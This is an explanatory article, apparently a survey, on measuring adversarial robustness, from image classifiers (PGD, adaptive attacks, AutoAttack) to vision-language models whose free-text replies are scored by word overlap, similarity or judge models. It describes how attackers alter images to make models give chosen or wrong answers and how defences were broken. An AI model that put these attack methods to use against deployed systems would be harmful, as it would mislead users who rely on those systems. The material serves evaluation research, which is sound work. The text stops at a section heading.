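# Measuring the adversarial robustness of vision-language models that answer in free text

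## How adversarial robustness is measured for image classifiers

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, such as a question about the image, and writes a reply in ordinary language. Like other neural networks that process images, it can fail when someone deliberately alters the image, even if the change is too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial image, and adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct output on such images. The standard way of measuring it comes from work on image classifiers, which are simpler systems that assign an image one label from a fixed list. Studies of vision-language models reuse the attacks from this earlier work, its limits on the attacker, and most of its vocabulary.

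### The perturbation budget

A robustness test must limit what the attacker can change. Otherwise, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier would correctly answer "dog", and the test would not measure robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore ask evaluators to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system, and permitted changes. For images, the usual limit on changes is a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any pixel value may change.

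A digital image stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3 per cent of the full range, so a value of 120 can end anywhere between 112 and 128. A budget of 4/255 halves the maximum change, and 16/255 doubles it to about 6 per cent, which often produces a faint grain in smooth areas such as sky. The budget limits the size of each change but not the number of values changed, and attackers normally change nearly all of them.

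The conventional budgets depend on the dataset. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The field settled on these sizes because changes within them should not alter the true label. For example, a picture of a cat altered by 8/255 still shows a cat. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers don't have to stay within such budgets, and they call the restriction highly limited. They defend it on the grounds that a model that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, though passing the test proves much less.

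### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy (or "clean" accuracy) is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the worst perturbation the budget allows. For a classifier *f* and *n* test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

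Here δ is the perturbation, and the condition under the "min" limits each entry of δ to at most ε in size. The bracketed term equals 1 if the classifier's label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Because the score is a minimum, an image scores 0 if even one allowed perturbation makes the label wrong. A perturbation of zero is allowed, so an image that the classifier gets wrong without any change also scores 0.

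Suppose a test has ten images and the evaluator has two attack programs, A and B. The last column of the table shows the outcome of a perfect search through every allowed perturbation, which no real evaluator can run.

| Image | Unaltered | Under attack A | Under attack B | Under a perfect search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right | right | right |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
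| 6 and 7 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 8 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Share right | 90% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

With either attack alone the evaluator would report 60 per cent. With both, an image counts as lost if either one succeeds, and only images 1 to 4 and 9 survive, which makes 50 per cent. The true figure is 40 per cent, because a damaging version of image 9 exists and neither program found it. (Someone who wanted to advertise the attacks could describe the combined result as a 44 per cent attack success rate: 4 of the 9 images that the classifier had right to begin with.)

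Checking every allowed image is infeasible for any real network. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and with a perturbation limit of 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings, which gives roughly 10 to the power 3,780 candidate images. Evaluators run attacks instead, which give an upper bound on robust accuracy. For some networks, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound. One small network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent and a measured one of 32.64 per cent, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. However, that network labels only 44.73 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and the proven bounds for larger, more accurate networks are usually far too low to be useful.

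An upper bound on robust accuracy is still useful, because a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is but never less robust. If two laboratories test the same classifier on the same images under the same perturbation budget and get different results, the lower accuracy is closer to the truth.

That convenience depends on three features of classification. The list of labels is closed, so a computer can check an answer with one comparison. Each image has one correct label. The output is also deterministic, meaning that the same image always gets the same label. Croce and colleagues bar randomised classifiers from their benchmark partly because the definition of robust accuracy changes when the answer can vary from run to run. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier whose randomness made it mislabel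 even unaltered images 5 to 10 per cent of the time. An attacker could beat it by submitting the same image repeatedly until the classifier mislabelled it.

Even when a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, it can be unclear what should count as a wrong answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that ImageNet has separate classes for German shepherds and Dobermans, and that mistaking one for the other may mean little. On ImageNet they therefore used targeted attacks, which must produce a particular label chosen in advance, rather than untargeted attacks, which succeed with any incorrect label. Every successful targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one, so robustness to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim.

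### Projected gradient descent

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack. PGD requires a loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to that label.

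1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every pixel value, the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget, so that it sits exactly at the limit. This is the "projection".
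5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end check whether the label has changed.

As a formula, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient and Π is the projection. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slight misnomer.) On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. A pixel value of 120 that starts at 117 and keeps getting the signal "up" moves to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, and then stops at 128.

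A classifier's measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack. The best CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The same classifier's accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent under an attack that took one large step along the gradient, 50.0 per cent under seven rounds of PGD, and 45.8 per cent under twenty rounds.

They had made that classifier robust by adversarial training. At each stage, they ran PGD against the current network and trained it to assign the correct labels to the resulting images. Nearly every strong defence since then has been a variant of this method.

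### Adaptive attacks

Many other defences appeared to work for only a few months. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, all said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them spoiled the gradient that PGD follows, so the attack missed damaging images that still existed within the budget. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the budgets that the defenders had chosen. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on spoiling the gradient, and it kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack.

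The repairs were often simple. If a defence first cleans the image with a filter that has no usable gradient, the attacker can run the full system forwards as normal, then treat the filter's output as identical to its input when computing the gradient backwards. The two are similar, so the resulting gradient is only slightly wrong and is good enough for the attack. If a defence randomly shifts or resizes the image, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

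An attack designed for one particular defence is called an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues think a test without adaptive attacks has very limited value, because existing attacks and their settings were all tuned on earlier defences. Defenders followed this advice, and by 2020 nearly all of them ran adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences and got past every one.

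One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept, so the loss has many small jumps, and the gradient on one side of a jump carries no information about the loss on the other. The designers reported 50.0 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255 for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of each image, then followed that average for 100 steps. This reduced robust accuracy to 0.16 per cent, much lower than adversarial training alone would have achieved.

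Most of these defenders seem to have taken care. They had tried to break their own systems, often by reusing an attack built for a different defence. The difficulty, as Athalye and colleagues describe it, is that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, aimed to design attacks that the evaluator doesn't have to tune. They started with PGD's step size, which people had chosen by guesswork. Their version, APGD (Auto-PGD), adjusts the step size automatically, so the evaluator chooses only the number of rounds. It starts with a step of twice the budget and checks progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if progress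 has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far.

Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD makes no progress. A defender can cause this by accident by training a network whose internal scores are large. Croce and Hein's loss divides the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a thousand doesn't change it.

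The new loss reduced robust accuracy more than the new step rule did. With cross-entropy, automatic steps lowered average robust accuracy across 43 classifiers by less than one point compared with the best hand-set PGD. Switching APGD to the new loss lowered it by another five and a half points. In one extreme case, a classifier's robust accuracy was 89.48 per cent under APGD with cross-entropy and zero with a targeted version of the new loss.

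AutoAttack combines four attacks: APGD with each of the two losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label; and Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes guided by the classifier's scores, without using gradients. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from published papers. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

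RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers, classifiers whose gradients are zero and classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each image, because no standard attack is reliable against them. They also raise a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. Square Attack does not use gradients and should find few adversarial examples that the other attacks missed, so a large drop probably means that the gradients are misleading.

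At about the same time, Tramèr and colleagues insisted that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The leaderboard gives this claim some support. MeanSparse, a method that adds an extra operation to an already trained network, scores 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack. On that basis, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names it the most robust CIFAR-10 model. An attack adapted to the extra operation lowers its score to 73.10 per cent, and RobustBench ranks it second.

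In April 2026, a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71 per cent robust accuracy and 93.68 per cent clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still lists it first. The highest robust accuracy in 2021 was 66.56 per cent. On the leaderboard, Mądry and colleagues' classifier, once the state of the art, scores 44.04 per cent, and an ordinary network with no defence scores 0.0 per cent.

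These figures apply only to their dataset and perturbation budget. The top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench reaches only 42.66 per cent robust accuracy at the same budget of 8/255. Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel reports 99.5 per cent clean accuracy for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, about six points above the most robust one.

### How a vision-language model produces a reply

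A typical vision-language model has three parts. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes them using LLaVA, an open model that many researchers attack. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that represent its content. The encoder is often CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions so that a picture and its caption get similar numbers. A connector, which in LLaVA is a small trained layer, converts the encoder's output into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the converted image and the user's question together and generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image, the question and the reply so far.

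Those probabilities are what an attacker needs. For an image *x*, a question *p* and a correct reply made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x,\,p)$$

which is cross-entropy again, added up over the reply. In an untargeted attack the attacker raises this loss within the budget. In a targeted attack the attacker writes down the desired text, puts it in place of the correct reply and lowers the loss. The gradient runs back through all three parts to the pixels, and PGD and APGD work as they do on a classifier.

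The final check for correctness does not carry over to free-text replies. A classifier is correct when its label matches the reference label. If the reference reply is "a dog lying on a sofa" and a vision-language model writes "a puppy asleep on a couch", the loss may be high even though the reply is correct. The formula for robust accuracy does not define when a free-text reply is wrong, so evaluators have to supply that rule.

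### White-box and transfer attacks

The gradient-based methods above assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights. This is realistic for open models such as LLaVA, but the companies behind most commercial assistants keep the weights private. An attacker can then send many queries and learn from the answers, much as Square Attack does. Another option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the adversarial image on open models, called surrogates, and hopes that it also works on the private one.

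Attacks are usually much weaker when they are computed on one model and transferred to another. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 classifier with seven-step PGD, using gradients from three different networks. The classifier's own gradients reduced its accuracy from 87.3 to 50.0 per cent. Gradients from a second copy, trained separately by the same method, reduced it only to 64.2 per cent, and gradients from a network of the same design trained without adversarial images reduced it only to 86.0 per cent.

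A model may withstand a transfer attack only because the attacker chose a poor surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues write that even the best transfer attacks on classifiers typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually cannot refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50 per cent.

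## What counts as a successful attack when the answer is open text

If a vision-language model is shown a photograph of a truck parked next to a bridge and asked "What is in this image?", it can answer correctly in thousands of ways. It can name the truck, the bridge or both, call the truck a lorry, or write a paragraph about the scene. It can also be partly wrong, such as by getting the truck right and the colour of the bridge wrong. If it generates text with some randomness, it can give both a good reply and a bad one to the same photograph. An evaluator who alters the photograph therefore can't determine whether the attack worked by comparing two labels, as they could with a classifier.

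### A formula that shows every choice

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define robustness for any model by the largest change that an attacker can cause in its output:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}\in C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),\,f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the output for the original input, *C(x)* is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, and $d_{\text{out}}$ is a distance between two outputs. For a classifier, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. There is no agreed distance for text. Counting changed letters or words doesn't capture meaning, and a language model's output is a probability distribution over many possible texts.

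Almost all the difficulty therefore sits inside $d_{\text{out}}$. Written out for *n* images, with every choice visible, the share of cases in which the model holds up is

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[A\big(\mathbf{1}[s(r_{i1},c_i)\ge\tau],\ \dots,\ \mathbf{1}[s(r_{ik},c_i)\ge\tau]\big)\Big],\qquad r_{ij}\sim G_d(x_i+\delta,\,p_i)$$

The model *G* produces *k* replies to each altered image, and the symbol 𝔼 means an average over the randomness in those replies. Everything else is up to the evaluator:

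| Symbol | Choice | Options for the truck photograph |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | the prompt | "What is in this image?" or "Is there a truck in this image?" |
| *d* | the decoding rule, by which the model picks each token | always the most probable token, or a random draw weighted by probability |
| *c* | the text to compare the reply with | an answer written by a person, the model's reply to the unaltered photograph, or the attacker's text |
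| *s* | the score | shared words, similarity of meaning, a judge model's rating |
| τ | the threshold | a similarity of 0.7, say |
| *A* and *k* | the pooling of *k* attempts | one bad reply is enough, or the average counts |

For a targeted attack, *c* is the attacker's text and the model withstands the attack if its reply is *not* similar to *c*, so the inequality reverses. Most studies report an attack success rate, which is 1 minus this quantity, computed using the perturbation their attack found instead of the true minimum.

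For a classifier, all these choices disappear, leaving the formula for robust accuracy. There is no prompt and no randomness, so all *k* attempts give the same result and pooling them changes nothing. The comparison text is the one correct label, the score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and any threshold above 0 and up to 1 gives the same result.

Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on the text the reply is compared with. If a model wrongly describes the unaltered photograph as "a bus next to a bridge", it has failed before any attack when the comparison is a person's answer, but when the comparison is its own earlier reply, an attack that happened to make it say "truck" would count as a success. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) define success both ways in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*. If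 an image has a label, an attack succeeds when the reply's similarity to the label falls below a threshold τ. If it has none, they use the similarity to the model's reply for the unaltered image.

### Six replies under five rules

In this example, the reference answer is "A truck parked next to a bridge", and the attacker wants the model to report an elephant. The table gives scores for six possible replies to the attacked photograph, with "hit" marking a successful attack. Word overlap is the share of the reference answer's six different words that appear in the reply, and an overlap below 50 per cent is a hit. For similarity, a hit is a score below 0.7. For the judge's rating, which runs from 1 (same meaning) to 10 (entirely wrong), a hit is 5 or higher. The overlaps are exact, but the similarities and ratings are invented for illustration.

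| Reply | Exact match | Word overlap | Similarity | Contains "elephant" | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry standing beside a bridge | hit | 33%, hit | 0.90 | no | 1 |
| A vehicle near a structure | hit | 17%, hit | 0.68, hit | no | 3 |
| A blurry abstract pattern | hit | 17%, hit | 0.45, hit | no | 10, hit |
| A bus parked next to a bridge | hit | 83% | 0.88 | no | 5, hit |
| An elephant next to a bridge | hit | 67% | 0.64, hit | yes, hit | 5, hit |
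| Sorry, I can't describe this image | hit | 0%, hit | 0.40, hit | no | 10, hit |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 67% | 67% | 17% | 67% |

Word overlap, similarity and the judge all give a success rate of 67 per cent, but the only successes all three count are the blurry pattern and the refusal. Word overlap gets the other four replies wrong. It counts the lorry and the vehicle as successful attacks, although both answers are true, and it misses the bus and the elephant because the rest of the sentence matches.

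Changing the similarity threshold would not fix this. The incorrect bus reply scores 0.88, higher than the correct vehicle reply at 0.68, so any threshold that accepts the vehicle also accepts the bus. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would halve the success rate to 33 per cent, even though the replies would be the same.

The keyword rule detects only the attacker's target word, "elephant". That is enough if the question is whether the attacker got the answer they wanted, although the rule would miss "a large grey animal with a trunk". Searching for the correct word, "truck", instead would mark "lorry" as wrong.

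An attack that makes the model refuse to answer is not clearly a success or a failure. The refusal contains no false statement, but the person who asked learns nothing. The attack succeeds if the attacker only wanted to stop the model from being useful, but not if the goal was to mislead that person.

### Rules that match words

Researchers have used versions of every measure in that table. The simplest compare strings. Exact match works for one-word answers, and captioning studies often use CIDEr, a weighted form of word overlap. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on such measures for captions and answers, because an attack can leave a sentence fluent and change only the concept or fact in it. In the bus example, only one word in seven differs, but it changes the meaning.

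String matching is more useful for targeted attacks, where the evaluator knows the target text in advance. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) count an attack as successful if the attacker's phrase, or one of a short list of close variants, appears anywhere in the reply, a test they call deliberately literal. They also measure how far the reply drifts from the one for the unaltered image, using a program that looks for shared runs of characters. This measure is reproducible, but it counts harmless rewording as drift.

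### Rules that measure similarity of meaning

A text encoder is a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. "Lorry" and "truck" should get a high score, whereas word overlap counts them as a mismatch.

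Kim and colleagues built a single perturbation, with a budget of 16/255, that an attacker can add to any image. They asked five models to name the main object in a word or phrase, with and without the perturbation, and used CLIP's text encoder to measure the similarity between the two replies. An attack succeeded if the similarity fell below 0.9, or below 0.8 in a second count. For captions of about ten words, they used thresholds of 0.7 and 0.6.

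They also applied the rule without an attack, which few evaluators seem to do, by comparing two replies to the same unaltered image. The table shows the resulting "success rates" at the 0.9 threshold, next to those of their own attack and of an older method that pushes the image encoder's final output away from its original value.

| Model | No attack | Older method | Kim and colleagues' attack |
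|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 3.5% | 23.3% | 94.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.4% | 26.9% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.4% | 78.8% | 96.4% |
| LLaVA | 22.1% | 67.9% | 97.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 42.5% | 45.1% | 89.9% |

On MiniGPT-4, the older method scores 45.1 per cent, only 2.6 points more than leaving the image unchanged, which scores 42.5. After JPEG compression, a mild defence, the older method also scores 42.5. The newer attack scores well above the unchanged image on every model, so its effect is real, but the size of the effect depends on the threshold. When the threshold is lowered from 0.9 to 0.8, the newer attack's success rate falls only from 96.1 to 92.5 per cent on LLaVA-1.5, but from 89.9 to 63.1 per cent on MiniGPT-4.

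Another option is to report the average similarity without a threshold. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025), in *MAA*, computed perturbations of up to 4/255 on a CLIP model and showed the resulting images to MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2. The replies had an average similarity to those for the unaltered images of 0.79 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.82 for Llama 3.2. To find the lower end of the scale, they shuffled the clean replies so that each was matched to the wrong image. This gave scores of 0.41 and 0.44, so the usable scale starts at about 0.4 rather than zero.

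Zhang and colleagues compared each attacked reply with several clean ones because the models answer differently from one query to the next. But they don't report how similar two clean replies are to each other. In tests by Kim and colleagues, two MiniGPT-4 captions of the same unaltered image had an average similarity of only 0.74. The prompts differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a similarity of 0.79 between attacked and clean replies could be mostly ordinary variation. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe the effect on these large models as weak.

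The score also depends on the encoder. For Llama 3.2, the average similarity of shuffled replies ranged from 0.30 to 0.63 across five CLIP text encoders. With the encoder that gave 0.63, a threshold of 0.6 would classify the average unrelated answer as unharmed.

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, found the same problem with encoders that other researchers had trained specifically to compare sentences. For captions from BLIP-2 under one attack, one encoder gave an average similarity of 0.11 and another gave 0.26. They also encountered the bus problem when one version of their own attack on LLaVA left the captions unusually similar to the originals, at 0.73. When they read the replies, they found that the model had replaced the right objects with related wrong ones, as with lionfish and sea anemone.

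### Judge models and narrower questions

A judge model can in principle tell a bus from a lorry. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the replies from before and after the attack and asked it to rate the deviation from 1 to 10. A 3 means minor drift or missing details, a 5 means noticeable errors with some of the core information intact, and a 10 means a completely fabricated or contradictory reply. They told the judge to treat a refusal or an irrelevant reply as a severe deviation and to prefer lower scores when unsure.

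The average rating was between about 2 and just over 3 without an attack, depending on the model, and between 8.5 and 9.6 with one. The judge gets the two replies but not the image, so it has to treat the reply to the clean image as correct. If the model mistakes a truck for a bus in the clean image but identifies it correctly in the attacked one, a judge that follows these instructions should count the correct reply as an error.

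Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate whether a caption was still consistent and whether an answer to a question was correct. Their attack altered about 1 per cent of the pixels, along two crossing lines. It lowered caption consistency by up to 58.6 points and answer correctness by up to 44.25.

For targeted attacks, the judge can compare the reply with what the attacker wanted. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) try to alter a source image so that the model describes it as if it were a chosen target image. The attacked model captions both the altered source and the target, and a judge rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. The judge is instructed to ignore fine detail and reward partial matches, so "an animal in water" would earn some credit if the target were a photograph of an elephant in a river.

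Success rate is a reasonable way to rank attacks because the same rule applies to all of them. One attack reached a success rate of 63.4 per cent with 50 optimisation steps from a learned starting point, against 61.6 per cent with 300 steps from a random start. Neither figure is the share of images in which the model fully recognised the target.

Liu and Lao keep the partial matches but grade them separately. A reply is "confirmed" if it contains the attacker's phrase nearly word for word, "partial" if it contains a similar phrase ("account number" for "card number"), and "weak" if it shares only the theme, such as the word "PRESIDENT" when the target was about an election. Readers can then decide which grades to count as successful attacks.

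The evaluator can also ask the model a yes-or-no question. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues wanted to hide one object in an image, for privacy, and leave the rest readable. No single similarity score can measure success at both, because a very high score would mean that the caption still mentioned the object. They therefore asked the model whether the object was in the image and measured caption similarity separately. LLaVA still detected the object in 1.7 per cent of cases.

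### Errors in both directions

A classifier's measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. When a model answers in open text, measured robustness can be wrong in either direction, because the success criterion can miss successful attacks or count failed ones, even if the attack itself stays the same.

A lenient criterion overstates the attack by counting harmless replies as successes. MiniGPT-4's 42.5 per cent with no attack is one example. Kim and colleagues' second measure is another. It counts an attack as successful unless the image's true ImageNet label is closer to the reply than any other label. Even on unaltered images, the true label was closest only 22 to 32 per cent of the time, so the measure would count more than two thirds of those images as successful attacks. Kim and colleagues report these clean figures alongside, so a careful reader can see the problem. ImageNet's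 labels are so specific that the measure can count a perfectly good reply, such as "dog" for a picture labelled "Maltese", as a success for the attacker.

A strict criterion misses attacks that worked. A search for the exact phrase "an elephant next to a bridge" would miss "there's an elephant by the bridge", even though that reply has the meaning the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao scored the same 6,615 pairs of replies in four ways, and the success rate ranged from 66.4 per cent when any marked drift in wording counted to 0.03 per cent when the attacker's phrase had to appear verbatim.

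Applying the success criterion to unaltered images, as Kim and colleagues did, shows whether it is too lenient, but not whether it is too strict. A strict criterion counts no successes on clean images, whether or not it would detect a real one. Someone has to read the model's replies to find out whether the criterion misses real successes.

A lenient success rule can become less reliable as the attack gets stronger. The formula takes a minimum over perturbations, so the attacker tries many and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If the score drops for rewordings as well as errors, the search will also find perturbations that only reword the answer, and the reported success rate will rise with the attacker's effort. A higher rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the attack is better or the rule is looser.

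### Whether the field can still measure progress

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue that this is one part of a much larger problem. Carlini and Tramèr between them broke a large share of the previous decade's classifier defences.

Rando and colleagues argue that researchers in that decade had a clear goal, a clear limit on the attacker and a simple measure, and still did not solve the problem. Research on language models has since lost all three advantages. The goal is now to stop "harmful" output, which has no formal definition. Early studies searched replies for fixed phrases, and later ones used another language model as the judge, which Rando and colleagues regard as circular. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still fail wherever the judge is wrong.

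The attacker's input is also no longer restricted. Harmful instructions are harmful whatever input produced them, so there is no obvious reason to restrict it. Because text is made of separate words, gradients are a poor guide for finding attacks, and people were still finding stronger attacks than programs could. Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

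Only some of this applies to the truck example. The right answer still depends on the picture, so it still makes sense to limit the perturbation. Pixel values vary almost smoothly, so attackers can still use gradients. But success still has no set definition, and researchers still rely on judges to supply one. The objection to perturbation limits applies again when an attacker uses a picture to extract harmful instructions, since those would be harmful with any picture.

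Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average. But security depends on the worst case, where they see little improvement, and unreliable evaluations make it hard to track even the progress that has occurred.

Schwinn and colleagues offer a better reply. They accept most of the diagnosis but think that evaluators can choose easier things to measure. A test could cover one narrow behaviour that a program can detect, such as the use of slurs, instead of "harm" in general. It could also track how much probability the model gives to a fixed target text instead of judging replies. Or a company could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a hidden trigger, so that everyone knows in advance that a successful attack exists. Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined sub-problems for scientific work, so the two sides disagree less than the subtitle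 suggests.

In the truck example, this would mean asking "Is there a truck in this image?", always taking the most probable token, and accepting only yes or no. This removes nearly every free choice in the formula, and the result is again close to robust accuracy.

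## White-box tests scored against reference answers

The tests most similar to those used for classifiers give the attacker the model's weights and score the model's replies against answers that people wrote in advance. These answers come from public datasets. COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of everyday photographs, have five human captions for each image. VQAv2 and TextVQA have ten human answers to each question about an image, and TextVQA's questions are about text in the image, such as a shop sign. A fixed formula computes the score, so two laboratories will give the same reply the same score, though they may doubt that the formula is a good measure.

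### How CIDEr scores a caption

CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation) takes every phrase of one to four words in the generated caption and checks which of them also occur in the reference captions. Rare phrases count for more. The weight of a phrase is the number of times it occurs in the caption, multiplied by

$$\log\frac{\text{number of images in the dataset}}{\text{number of images whose references contain the phrase}}$$

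The word "a" turns up in the references of nearly every image, so its weight is close to zero. For each phrase length *n*, the weights of all the phrases in a caption form a list of numbers, $g_n$. CIDEr takes the cosine similarity between the list for the generated caption *c* and the list for each of the *m* references $s_j$, then averages over the references and the four lengths:

$$\text{CIDEr}(c)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g_n(c),\,g_n(s_j)\big)$$

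Suppose the truck photograph from the earlier example has the single reference "A truck parked next to a bridge" and belongs to a dataset of 10,000 images. The words "parked", "next", "to" and "standing" each occur in the references of 1,000 images, so with base-10 logarithms they each have a weight of 1. The words "truck", "bus", "bridge" and "beside" each occur in the references of 100 images and have a weight of 2. The word "lorry" occurs in the references of 10 images and has a weight of 3.

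The false caption "A bus parked next to a bridge" shares "parked", "next", "to" and "bridge" with the reference. The products of the matching weights sum to 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7, and both lists of weights have length √11, so the cosine is 7/11, or 0.64. The true caption "A lorry standing beside a bridge" shares only "bridge", so its cosine is 4/(√11 × √18), or 0.28. The table's values for longer phrases are calculated on the assumption that all phrases have equal weight.

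| Phrase length | Bus caption (false) | Lorry caption (true) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 2 words | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 3 words | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 words | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Papers multiply the result by 1,000. (The version in common use also lowers the score a little when the two captions differ in length, which this example ignores.) A caption would score 1,000 only if it were identical to all five references, and five people rarely write the same sentence. If the other four references shared no phrases with either caption, the bus caption would score 120 and the lorry caption 23. LLaVA averages about 115 on unaltered COCO photographs, so a caption that mistakes a truck for a bus can score above that average, and a correct caption in British English can score low enough to look like the result of a successful attack.

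### How soft accuracy scores an answer

For questions, a reply gets full marks if at least three of the ten people gave the same answer, and partial credit otherwise:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

The official version applies this rule ten times, leaving out a different person each time, and averages the results. Suppose the question is "What colour is the truck?" and seven people answered "red", two "maroon" and one "dark red". A model that answers "red" scores 1. If it answers "maroon", two of the ten rounds count one matching answer and the other eight count two, so the score is (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3)/10 = 0.6. "Dark red" scores 0.3.

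If the reference answer is "red", "crimson" and "blue" both score 0. The formula gives no credit for a near match, so a fluent false sentence can't earn points through shared words the way it can with CIDEr. "The truck is red" also scores 0, so evaluators tell the model to answer in a word or short phrase. A false answer can still earn credit if some of the ten people made the same mistake.

### The attack ensemble

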